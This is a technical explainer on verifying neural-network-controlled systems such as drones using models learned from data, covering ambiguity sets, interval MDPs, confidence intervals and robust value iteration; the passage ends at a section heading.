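# Verifying AI systems with models learned from data: epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity sets

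## Models learned from data and what they leave unknown

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property, and the proof is about a model of the system. Chip designers have such a model because they designed the circuit. Nobody has an exact model of how a drone, car or robot controlled by a neural network will behave in the world, so engineers estimate one from a finite record of what the system did. If the estimate is wrong, a property proved for the estimated model may not hold for the real system. One remedy is to prove the property for every model consistent with the record.

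### Systems, policies and specifications

Suppose a neural network flies a drone through a building. The drone's state is its position and velocity. Several times a second, the network reads the state and picks an action, in this case a thrust. The drone then moves to a new state that depends partly on the thrust and partly on chance, such as a gust. The rule for picking actions is the policy. The log of a flight is a trajectory, and each step in it (a state, an action and the next state) is a transition.

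The usual model of such a system is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function P that gives the transition probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Once a policy determines how actions are chosen, the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) calls the requirement of exact transition probabilities "often prohibitive in practice".

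The specification is the property to prove. A common one is reach-while-avoid, which requires the system to reach a target region and avoid obstacles on the way. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) defines it with a goal set G inside a safe set Z and a deadline of K steps. A run succeeds if the state lies in G at some step k′ ≤ K and in Z at every step up to k′. A drone that reaches G at step nine and hits a wall at step ten still satisfies this definition, so ruling out collisions after the goal is reached requires a different specification.

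For a system without randomness, verification returns yes or no. A random system usually can't be guaranteed to meet its specification, since a strong enough gust will make almost any drone controller fail. Verification then means computing or bounding the probability that the specification holds, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. A lower bound of 0.95 means that in the long run at least 95 in 100 flights from the given starting state would succeed. Verification checks an existing policy, such as the neural network that already flies the drone. Synthesis searches for a policy, such as a replacement for that network, ideally the one with the highest probability of success, and returns it with its bound.

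### Wind and mass

The drone in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* flies in wind, and its mass is known only to be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. In the model, a thrust u over a short time τ changes the velocity by τu/m, where m is the mass, so the same thrust changes the velocity of the lightest drone by about two-thirds more than that of the heaviest.

Wind is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system itself. Weather records can show how often gusts of each strength occur, but no number of records can determine what the next gust will be. The mass is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the true model. It is the same on every flight and could be measured with a kitchen scale. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

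The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin flip, which most people would treat as aleatoric, though a coin of unknown bias involves both kinds. Transition probabilities learned from data also involve both, because they describe randomness in the system and the engineer does not know their values.

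One could put a probability distribution on the mass as well and average over it, which is sensible if someone knows how the masses of a production run vary. Without such knowledge, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, see no logical justification for treating the unknown value as random. Averaging can also hide poor performance on a particular drone. If a policy succeeds on 99% of flights with a light drone and 81% with a heavy one, and the two masses are equally likely, the average is 90%, but the heavy drone still succeeds on only 81% of its flights. A substantial literature nevertheless treats the unknown model as a random variable. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, place averaging and worst-case analysis in one framework, as two attitudes to the same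 spread of possible models.

### How a correct proof can certify an unsafe system

The simplest way to use data is to estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency and verify the resulting model as if it were correct. An invented example shows what can go wrong. The specification requires a drone to fly through ten doorways without a collision with probability at least 0.9. The log contains one collision in 100 doorway passages. The estimated collision rate is therefore 1%, and the estimated probability of ten clean passages is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904, so the model meets the specification.

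Now suppose the true collision rate is 3%. The probability of ten clean passages is then about 0.74, so the certificate is false even though every step of the verification was correct. A log this favorable is not very unusual, since a drone with a 3% collision rate will have at most one collision in 100 passages about one time in five.

Long tasks make this worse, because a small error in one transition probability compounds over many steps. Synthesis also makes it worse, because a search for the policy with the highest estimated success tends to favour policies whose success the model overestimates. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warned that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems.

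In their drone study, Badings and colleagues compared a controller that allowed for a range of possible masses with a baseline that assumed exactly 1 kg. They reduced the wind to almost nothing so that only the mass could cause failures. The drone had to reach a position 8 units away within 12 time steps while keeping its speed below 10. They then simulated drones of other masses and counted the starting states from which the success rate fell below the bound computed in advance. At the edge of the mass range, this happened for 6% of starting states with the baseline and for none with the controller that allowed for the whole range. That controller also met its bound for masses well outside the range.

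Any broken bound is a failure of the method, even though six percent is a small figure and counts broken bounds rather than crashes, because the bounds are supposed to be guarantees. The robust controller's success outside its range is a hint that worst-case bounds tend to have slack.

### Ambiguity sets

An ambiguity set, often called an uncertainty set, is a set of models or probability distributions that the analyst treats as possible. In a robust MDP, each state-action pair has a set of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. If lower and upper bounds on each transition probability define this set, the model is an interval MDP. Each member of an ambiguity set is an ordinary probabilistic model that represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between members represents epistemic uncertainty.

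Verification over a set 𝓜 looks for the worst member:

p = the minimum, over all models M in 𝓜, of the probability under M that the specification holds.

If the true model is in 𝓜, its probability of success is at least p, even if nobody knows which member of 𝓜 it is.

In the doorway example, a standard 95% confidence bound on one collision in 100 passages puts the collision rate at no more than about 4.7%. The ambiguity set contains every rate from zero up to that figure. At the highest rate, the drone gets through ten doorways with probability 0.62, so the certified lower bound is 0.62, compared with 0.904 from the single best estimate. The true probability is 0.74, so the bound is valid but conservative by 0.12. The drone is now correctly refused a certificate at 0.9. But a drone with a true collision rate of 1% would also have been refused on the same log, and its makers would have had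 to collect much more data.

### A guarantee with two probabilities in it

The 95% and the 0.62 are probabilities of different things. Guarantees of this sort have the general form: with confidence 1−β over the data, the specification holds with probability at least p. In symbols, with D for the data and M* for the true model,

Pr over D [ Pr under M* (specification holds) ≥ p(D) ] ≥ 1−β.

The inner probability is about flights and comes from wind and other randomness in the system. The outer probability is about the data set, which might have come out differently. The bound p(D) depends on the data, so a second round of data collection would give a different number. The confidence level describes the procedure. Of all the data sets the engineers might have drawn, a fraction of at least 1−β lead to a true bound. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular drone is safe.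 Samari and colleagues carefully distinguish the two uses of probability. They also connect such guarantees with the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework of learning theory, and papers in the field often call them PAC-style.

For most decisions, the confidence 1 − β and the success probability p should not be multiplied into a single figure, because a misleading data set affects every flight of every drone that relies on it, while a gust affects only one flight. Their product is a lower bound on the chance that one flight succeeds, as calculated before the data are collected. A certificate with β = 0.05 and p = 0.9999 and another with β = 0.000001 and p = 0.95 both give a product of about 0.95. Over 10,000 flights, the first allows an average of at most one failure, but there is a chance of up to one in twenty that the data were misleading, in which case it puts no limit on the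 failures. The second allows an average of up to 500 failures, but the chance that the data were misleading is at most one in a million.

More data also affects the two quantities differently. For the sampling bounds in the drone study, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. With logarithmic growth, cutting β from one in a hundred to one in ten billion takes roughly five times the data, which is why papers can report very high confidence levels with relatively few extra samples. The failure probability has a floor, because more data can raise p towards the true probability of success but, except in a fraction β of cases, not past it. Raising p further requires a better policy or calmer weather.

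Because p is a lower bound on the probability of success, 1−p is only an upper bound on the failure rate, and its tightness depends on the method. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri and Soudjani (2026) build interval models from noisy transition data. They first establish, with a stated confidence, that the model captures the true transition probabilities, and then compute a lower bound on the probability of success. On benchmarks such as a pendulum swing-up and a planar robot, their bounds were up to 25 percentage points higher than those of a leading earlier method. The physical systems were the same, but the form of the model set and the policy computed from it were different.

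The drone study's theorem holds for every mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg, with at least a certain probability over the wind, and with a stated confidence over the 20,000 noise samples used to estimate the wind's effects. The confidence level does not apply to the mass range, which was assumed and did not come from data. The theorem gives no guarantee for a drone outside that range, such as one of 1.4 kg.

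### Where the idea came from

Researchers used sets of transition probabilities before they applied them to statistical error. Jonsson and Larsen (1991), in *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, introduced the interval Markov chain by labelling a system's transitions with sets of allowed probabilities. The sets gave designers freedom, since any system whose probabilities fell inside them counted as a correct implementation. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997; journal version 2000), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, added actions and used upper and lower bounds on the parameters to define a set of exact MDPs. They intended the bounds to represent uncertainty about the parameters, and also to cover the differences between similar states when many are lumped into one. Current methods for continuous systems still rely on this lumping.

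The statistical reading came with robust dynamic programming, which computes policies against the worst model in the set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practitioners at the time ignored estimation errors, and proposed building the sets from the confidence regions of the estimates. Iyengar follows a convention in decision analysis that uses "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui arrived at similar methods and found that, for suitably chosen sets, robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost". Wiesemann and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, described nearly the method used today, which takes an observed history, derives a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1−β, and finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over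 that region.

In an early paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that intervals may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They preferred sets based on likelihood, but intervals have become the most common choice.

### Indirect and direct methods

Methods for deriving a guarantee from data are either indirect or direct. Indirect methods fit a model and then verify it. They can use any model-based verification technique, but their weakness is the mismatch between the fitted model and the real system, which Samari and colleagues describe as difficult to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. Direct methods derive the guarantee from recorded data without fitting a model. For example, they can search for a barrier certificate, a function of the state with a level that separates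 the starting states from the unsafe ones, and check its defining conditions at sampled states.

Direct methods avoid modelling error but, like indirect methods, must draw conclusions about the whole system from a finite record that does not contain all its behaviour. They therefore need a justification for extending conclusions from observed cases to unobserved ones. This can be a statistical argument from independent samples, a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states, or prior knowledge of the form of the equations. An indirect method uses an ambiguity set for this purpose. The engineer fits a model and verifies it along with all the others that the data have not ruled out.

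The first two of those arguments typically require many separate runs from chosen or randomly drawn starting states, which is seldom possible with a real drone or chemical plant. Samari and colleagues conclude that such methods are primarily suited to simulators. A guarantee based on simulated runs applies to the simulator, and extending it to the physical system requires a further argument about how closely the two agree.

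## From transition counts to probability intervals

The simplest ambiguity sets come from counting. Suppose a system has finitely many states, the engineers can always tell which one it is in, and the log records every transition. For each state s and action a, they count the number of times N that the system took action a in state s, and the number of those times k that it then moved to a given next state s′. The frequency p̂ = k/N estimates the transition probability P(s, a, s′). Putting a confidence interval around every such estimate produces an interval MDP, and *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) treats this as a standard way to learn one.

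Counting transitions is statistically the same as counting heads from a biased coin. Each time the system takes action a in state s, it either moves to s′ or doesn't, and the probability of moving to s′ is always the same because an MDP's transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

### Intervals for a single transition

Suppose a vehicle left the road in 30 of 1,000 observed steps. The estimated probability of leaving the road is then 3% per step, and the estimated probability of staying on it for ten steps is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74. The true rate of leaving may be higher than 3%, and a guarantee has to allow for that.

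Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √( ln(2/γ) / 2N ),

cut off at 0 and 1. Whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it with probability at least 1−γ over the data. With γ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the half-width is 0.043. The leaving rate could then be as high as 7.3%, and at that rate the vehicle survives ten steps with probability 0.47.

Much of the drop from 0.74 to 0.47 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from the data. The inequality holds for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, so the interval's width depends on N but not on p̂. But over 1,000 tosses, the observed frequency of a coin that lands the same way 97% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a fair coin.

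The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper end is the leaving rate at which 30 or fewer departures in 1,000 steps would have a probability of exactly γ/2, and its lower end is the rate at which 30 or more would. Writing B(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the interval runs

from B(γ/2; k, N−k+1) to B(1−γ/2; k+1, N−k),

with a lower end of 0 if k = 0 and an upper end of 1 if k = N. For the vehicle it runs from 2.0% to 4.3%, and the ten-step survival probability at the upper end is 0.65. If only the upper end matters and the engineers decide so in advance, they can spend the whole of γ on it, as in the doorway example. This raises the figure to 0.66.

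A Clopper-Pearson interval is never wider than the Hoeffding interval for the same data, and the difference is greatest for rare events, which are usually the ones that matter for safety. With departures still at 3%, Hoeffding's inequality would need nearly twelve times as many steps to bring the upper end down to 4.3%. The gain is much smaller for probabilities near one half. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) calculated how many samples standard verification benchmarks would need to estimate every probability to a fixed precision in the worst case, p̂ = 1/2. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson cut the number by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44.

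### A bound on a whole distribution

An action may have many possible next states, and the estimates for all of them come from the same N samples. The Weissman bound limits their total error. If there are r possible next states, then with probability at least 1−γ,

Σ |p̂(s′) − P(s, a, s′)| ≤ √( 2 ln((2^r − 2)/γ) / N ),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The left side is the L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions. For r = 2 the bound is identical to Hoeffding's.

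For larger r, whether separate Hoeffding intervals or the Weissman bound is tighter depends on how many of the next states are bad. Suppose an action has ten possible next states, each observed 100 times in 1,000 samples, and the overall error probability is 0.05. If one of the ten is a crash, the Hoeffding intervals allow a crash probability of up to 0.155, and the Weissman bound allows 0.170. If five are crashes, the Hoeffding intervals allow all five estimates to be too low at once, for a total crash probability of up to 0.77, while the Weissman bound allows 0.57. Clopper-Pearson intervals reduce this gap but do not close it.

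The term 2^r makes the Weissman bound loose for actions with many next states. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend rewriting the model so that each action has only two, for example by splitting a ten-way choice into a sequence of two-way choices. The Weissman bound then has no advantage over Hoeffding's, and they estimate each probability separately.

### Dividing β among the transitions

The ambiguity set contains the true model only if every interval contains its true probability. If each of m intervals is wrong with probability at most γ, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most mγ, however the errors are related. Setting γ = β/m therefore gives an overall confidence of at least 1−β.

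Putting this into Hoeffding's formula gives the number of samples that each state-action pair needs for a half-width of ε:

N ≥ ln(2m/β) / 2ε².

Narrow intervals require many samples. With β = 0.05 and a single interval, a half-width of 0.01 takes about 18,400 samples, and a half-width of 0.001 takes a hundred times as many. The number of intervals matters much less because it appears inside the logarithm. For 10,000 intervals and a half-width of 0.01, each state-action pair needs about 64,500 samples, or 3.5 times as many as for one interval.

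If the vehicle's leaving rate is one of 10,000 probabilities in a larger model and there is no extra data, its own bound gets worse:

| Interval | Upper end, alone | Ten-step survival | Upper end, one of 10,000 | Ten-step survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.3% | 0.47 | 11.0% | 0.31 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 4.3% | 0.65 | 6.2% | 0.53 |

The logarithm applies to the number of samples per state-action pair, and the total also grows with the number of pairs. If the 10,000 transitions belong to 5,000 pairs, 64,500 samples per pair comes to more than 300 million. A real log also contains far more samples for some pairs than for others. For a pair with no samples, the only valid interval is 0 to 1.

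The union bound makes γ tiny, and some popular intervals have too little coverage at such small values. One is the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, which Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend, with a theorem incorrectly stating that it always has the required coverage. For γ = 0.000005, the share of each of the 10,000 intervals, and N = 1,000, a single observed departure gives a lower end slightly above one in 100,000. If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, about 1% of data sets contain at least one departure, so the interval misses the true rate about 2,000 times as often as the permitted rate γ. The Clopper-Pearson interval does not have this problem.

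### Transitions that never appear in the data

Now suppose the vehicle did not leave the road at all in 1,000 steps. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its leaving rate is 0.3% per step. The resulting lower bound on the probability of staying on the road is 0.97 over the next ten steps, 0.05 over the next 1,000, and 0 over unlimited time. The last bound is valid but useless. The true probability of staying on the road forever is 1 if the leaving rate is zero and 0 if it is positive, and we cannot determine from a finite log which case holds.

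Specifications without a deadline are common in verification, and many of them depend on which transitions are possible at all. Suilen and colleagues note in their survey of robust MDPs that statistical methods for such specifications offer "anytime" or best-effort guarantees. The bounds are valid whenever the computation stops, but nobody can say in advance how much data is needed to make them tight.

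Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, get around the problem with an extra assumption. Statistical model checking simulates a system and draws statistical conclusions about whether it meets a specification. They assume that the user knows a number p_min > 0 and that every possible transition has at least this probability. If a transition exists, the chance of missing it in n attempts is then at most (1−p_min)^n, so it is safe to rule out an unseen transition, with error probability γ, after

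n ≥ ln γ / ln(1−p_min)

attempts. For p_min = 1/3 and γ = 0.1, six attempts are enough. For p_min = 0.001 and γ = 0.000005, it takes about 12,200, and for a p_min of one in a million, about 12 million.

The algorithm alternates between simulating the system and computing a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching a goal. For each action, it takes the lower ends of the confidence intervals, which add up to less than 1. It counts the leftover probability as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and in five samples it reaches the goal once and the dead end four times. At γ = 0.1, a one-sided Hoeffding bound gives the dead end a probability of at least 0.32, so the probability of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion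 steps before changing its bounds.

If an algorithm checks its bounds repeatedly and stops when the result is good enough, each check is another chance for the bounds to be wrong. Ashok and colleagues allow for this by giving half of β to the first round, a quarter to the second and so on, so that the total error probability never exceeds β. They also use p_min to divide each round's share, since no action can have more than 1/p_min possible next states.

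The algorithm ran on 16 benchmarks for 30 minutes each. Given only p_min, it brought the gap between the two bounds below 0.1 on six benchmarks and did not shrink the gap at all on five. When it was also given the number of next states for each action, it brought the gap below 0.01 on 15 of the 16. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding out which transitions exist rather than in estimating their probabilities.

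Ashok and colleagues call p_min a relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios. This is true of a model written in software, where p_min can be read from the source code, and of chemical reactions whose rates have known bounds. The assumption is much harder to justify for a vehicle, because nobody knows the probability of the rarest event it can encounter, and that probability can't be estimated from a log that doesn't contain the event.

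Many other methods assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible, and replace every lower end of 0 with a small positive number ε. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that this replacement matters for complex specifications, whose truth can depend on which transitions exist, whereas the standard algorithms for checking whether a system reaches a goal can work with intervals that include zero. The new interval contains the true probability only if ε is no larger than that probability, so the user still needs a lower bound such as p_min.

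### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior distribution over the unknown probability and updates it on the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated distribution. With a uniform prior and 30 departures in 1,000 steps, the interval's upper end is 4.3%, nearly identical to Clopper-Pearson's.

Given the log and the prior, the leaving rate lies inside a 95% credible interval with probability 95%, which is what most people want to know. The 95% of a confidence interval describes only the procedure that produces it. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of possible logs give an interval containing it. A credible interval has this property only on average over rates drawn from the prior, and for a particular vehicle, far fewer than 95% of logs may give an interval containing the true rate. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see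 no way to justify a prior for a general system, though they accept them where the prior is known.

The prior matters most for unseen transitions. Suppose an analyst assigns probability one half to leaving the road being impossible, and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps without a departure, the probability that it is impossible is 99.9%. The analyst can now draw a conclusion about unlimited time, which the confidence interval did not allow. But this conclusion depends on having initially assigned one half to impossibility. With a uniform prior, an analyst would conclude from the same log that the vehicle is certain to leave the road eventually.

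Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a Bayesian method that updates the ends of an interval directly. Each transition has a current interval and a strength n, which is the number of past observations that the interval is supposed to be worth. After N new samples with k moves to s′, each end of the interval becomes

(n × old end + k) / (n + N).

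The strength is a range, such as 5 to 10. If the observed frequencies all fall within the old bounds, the method uses the larger strength. If any falls outside, it uses the smaller strength, so the new data count for more and the interval may widen again. The system repeatedly explores under an optimistic policy, updates the intervals and computes a policy for the worst case, and the user can stop it at any time.

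With the paper's default settings, one update on the vehicle's 1,000 steps gives an interval from 3.0% to 4.0% and a ten-step survival probability of 0.67. This result is slightly better than Clopper-Pearson's, but the interval has no confidence level and is not a credible interval. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the sampling error of a frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough data the interval becomes too narrow. If the true rate is 3% and the method processes 100,000 steps in one batch, the upper end falls below the true rate in about 43% of data sets.

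In the experiments, the method was the first to find an optimal policy in all six test environments, which included an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and a grid with traps. It generally predicted lower performance than the policies achieved, while point estimates were particularly prone to predicting too much. The comparison with Hoeffding intervals is harder to interpret because the formula printed in the paper divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error probability by that number. Intervals computed that way would be far too narrow, so if the experiments used the printed formula, they did not test the standard method.

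The clearest advantage appeared when the environment changed. One test environment is a chain of 30 states in which one action usually moves forward and another usually returns the system to the start. After between 100 and 100,000 trajectories, Suilen and colleagues swapped the two actions' probabilities. They also capped the strength to limit how much old data could outweigh new data. Their method was the only one tested that found the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. They left the Hoeffding intervals out of this test because the guarantee those intervals provide applies only to a fixed distribution. Their own method has no guarantee after the swap either.

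### Getting more from the same data

Better formulas for single intervals save a modest amount of data, but knowledge of the system's structure can save much more. Some probabilities don't affect the answer. For example, if one action in a state is certain to reach the goal, the other actions there don't matter, and the engineers need not allocate any of β to them. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined several such shortcuts with better intervals. On nine benchmark problems, they matched the precision of the usual method with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, though that precision was sometimes very poor. On a model of a wireless network, the usual method left an interval of width 0.91 after about 2.5 million samples, and the improved method needed about 179,000 to match it.

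Independence between parts of a system can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) gives the example of a network in which each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. If ten machines form a ring, and we ignore the administrator's actions, the network has 1,024 states and over a million possible transitions. But each machine has only eight local situations, so 80 failure probabilities describe the whole network. The paper reports that such structure can improve sample efficiency by orders of magnitude.

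The paper stresses that a large model divides β among very many transitions. In the ring, this division accounts for only about a factor of two in the saving, because β enters through a logarithm. The rest comes from reusing data, since every recorded step gives an observation of all ten machines and the same local situation recurs in many states of the network. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues rely on the same kind of independence to obtain the improved bounds described earlier.

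If the ten machines are identical, the engineers can pool their counts and estimate eight probabilities instead of 80. This is parameter tying, and it requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. In their 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that are different but depend on the same unknown quantities. Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of successful communication is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. A confidence interval from l to u at one position then gives the constraint

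l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u,

and the ambiguity set contains only the pairs (θ₁, θ₂) that satisfy the constraints from every position.

Shared reliabilities can give a useful bound even for a transition that the log does not contain. Suppose data from one position put θ₁ between 0.8 and 0.9, and data from another put θ₂ between 0.6 and 0.7. At a third position, which the rover has never visited, both weights are one half. The ordinary method gives an interval from 0 to 1 there, while the shared reliabilities give one from 0.7 to 0.8. However, this narrower interval depends on the formula being correct. If dust also affects reception at the third position, the true probability may lie outside the interval, and the data from the other two positions would not reveal the error.

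Shared quantities also make the worst case harder to find, because the probabilities in different states can no longer vary independently. Computing the best policy against such a set is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace the set with larger ones that are easier to search, which loses some of the precision gained.

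## Computing worst-case guarantees over an ambiguity set

An interval MDP normally contains infinitely many models, so checking them one at a time is impossible. The standard method finds the worst one by treating the problem as a game. In each state, the agent picks an action, and an imagined opponent called nature picks the next-state probabilities from the ambiguity set. The system then moves at random according to these probabilities, and the game repeats. The agent maximises the probability of success and nature minimises it. Nature is an opponent because the guarantee has to hold for whichever permitted model is true, not because wind or traffic is assumed to be hostile.

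### The robust Bellman equation

Take a reach-while-avoid specification with a deadline of K steps. Let V_k(s) be the probability of success that the agent can guarantee from state s with k steps left. It is 1 if s is in the goal set and 0 if s is unsafe. In every other state, V₀(s) is 0 because time has run out, and for k ≥ 1

V_k(s) = max over actions a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

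where the sum runs over all next states s′. Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted next-state distributions after action a in state s. For one such distribution P, the sum is the guaranteed probability of success from the next state onwards, averaged over the next states. The minimum is nature's choice of distribution, and the maximum is the agent's choice of action. This is the robust Bellman equation. The equation for an ordinary MDP is the same without the minimum.

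Robust value iteration computes V₁ from V₀, then V₂ from V₁, and so on. After K rounds it gives a guarantee for every starting state, and the maximising actions form a policy. To verify an existing policy, the engineers replace the maximum with the action the policy picks. If the objective is a total reward, the equation gains a term R(s, a) for the current step's reward. Many papers also multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Without a deadline, the computation continues until the values converge.

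The worst-case guarantee holds with the same confidence level as the ambiguity set, even for a policy chosen with the same data. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) leave the proof as an exercise. If the true model is in the set, every policy does at least as well in reality as in its worst case over the set, so the guarantee holds for whichever policy the search returns. A search over a single estimated model doesn't provide this guarantee.

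### Solving nature's problem by sorting

In an interval MDP, nature's minimisation needs only a sort. Suppose an action has three possible next states, whose values are the guaranteed probabilities of success from there:

| Next state | Value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

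The algorithm first gives every next state its lower bound, which uses up 0.6 of the probability. It then distributes the remaining 0.4, starting with the worst next state and filling each one to its upper bound before moving to the next-worst. A has room for 0.4, so it receives all of it. The worst-case value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. If A's upper bound were 0.3, A would receive only 0.2 of the remainder, B would receive the other 0.2, and the value would be 0.5.

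No permitted distribution gives a lower value, because in any other one, some probability could still be moved from a better next state to a worse one. Filling from the best next state downwards gives the best case, which is 0.8 in the table.

The best case is also useful because, if the true model is in the set, a policy's true success probability lies between its worst-case and best-case values. If the required probability falls between these values, more data may show whether the policy meets the requirement. If the required probability is above the best case, the existing data are enough to reject the policy at the stated confidence.

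Suilen and colleagues also give a similar solution for the L1 sets that come from the Weissman bound. If the permitted L1 distance is d, nature moves up to d/2 of probability from the best next states to the worst. In the earlier example with ten possible next states, d is 0.14, so the bound allowed a crash probability 0.07 above the estimate.

### Rectangular sets

The equation above lets nature choose the transition probabilities separately for every state-action pair. This is correct if the ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that it is a product of separate sets, one for each pair. Interval MDPs have this property. In an s-rectangular set, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but those in different states are still independent. In a non-rectangular set, the probabilities in different states are linked. A drone of unknown mass gives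 a non-rectangular set, because the same mass affects the probabilities in every state.

When states are linked, the worst choice in one state may rule out the worst choice in another, so minimising state by state no longer finds the worst member of the set. The general problem is NP-hard even when the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every node once and return to the start. The system moves along the links of the network and earns a reward whenever it is at the starting node. The ambiguity set contains all transition probabilities for which those into each node add up to 1, as those out of it do.

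To keep the reward low, nature has to delay each return to the start. Under the condition on incoming probabilities, the average return time cannot exceed the number of nodes, n. The discounted reward reaches its lowest conceivable value only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that could always find nature's best choice could therefore decide whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-complete problem. The difficulty arises because the condition on incoming probabilities links the states.

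Wiesemann and colleagues worked out how the form of the set affects both the policy the agent needs and how hard it is to evaluate a given policy. Their results apply when rewards are discounted and nature makes one choice and keeps it. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

| Ambiguity set | Form of an optimal policy | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | One action per state | Polynomial time |
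| Convex, s-rectangular | Random choice with fixed probabilities in each state | Polynomial time |
| Convex, non-rectangular | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, (s,a)-rectangular | One action per state | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, s-rectangular | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex, non-rectangular | Random choice that depends on the history | NP-hard |

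For nonconvex sets, even nature's problem at a single state-action pair can be hard. There is also little hope of extending the Bellman equation to a wider class of convex sets. Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed and bounded convex set, the equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. A particular problem may still be easier than this suggests, since the theorem requires the equation to work for every possible reward.

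### The cost of treating states as independent

Engineers can still apply the robust Bellman equation to a non-rectangular set. The computation returns the worst case over the set's rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Since the extension includes every model in the original set, the guarantee is valid, but it may be much lower than the original set's true worst case.

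Suppose a drone has to climb over a wall and then fly down a gusty corridor. The lightest possible drone clears the wall with probability 0.99 and gets through the corridor with probability 0.80. The heaviest clears the wall with probability 0.80 and gets through the corridor with probability 0.99. Either drone completes the flight with probability 0.79, and if both probabilities change linearly with mass, every drone in between does better. The rectangular computation gives 0.64 because it combines the heaviest drone's probability at the wall with the lightest drone's probability in the corridor, although no single drone has both.

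Statistical errors can combine in the same way. Suppose a drone must fly through ten doorways with separate collision rates, and the log shows one collision in 100 passages for each. Dividing an error probability of 0.05 among ten one-sided intervals gives an upper bound of 7.2% per doorway, which guarantees a probability of only 0.47 that the whole flight is collision-free. But that worst case assumes the log understated the collision rate at all ten doorways at once. A single 95% bound on the sum of the ten rates, based on ten collisions in 1,000 passages, raises the guarantee to 0.83. The set behind this bound is non-rectangular, because a high rate at one doorway limits how high the rates at the others can be. Its worst case happens to be easy to find in this example.

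### Whether nature sees the action

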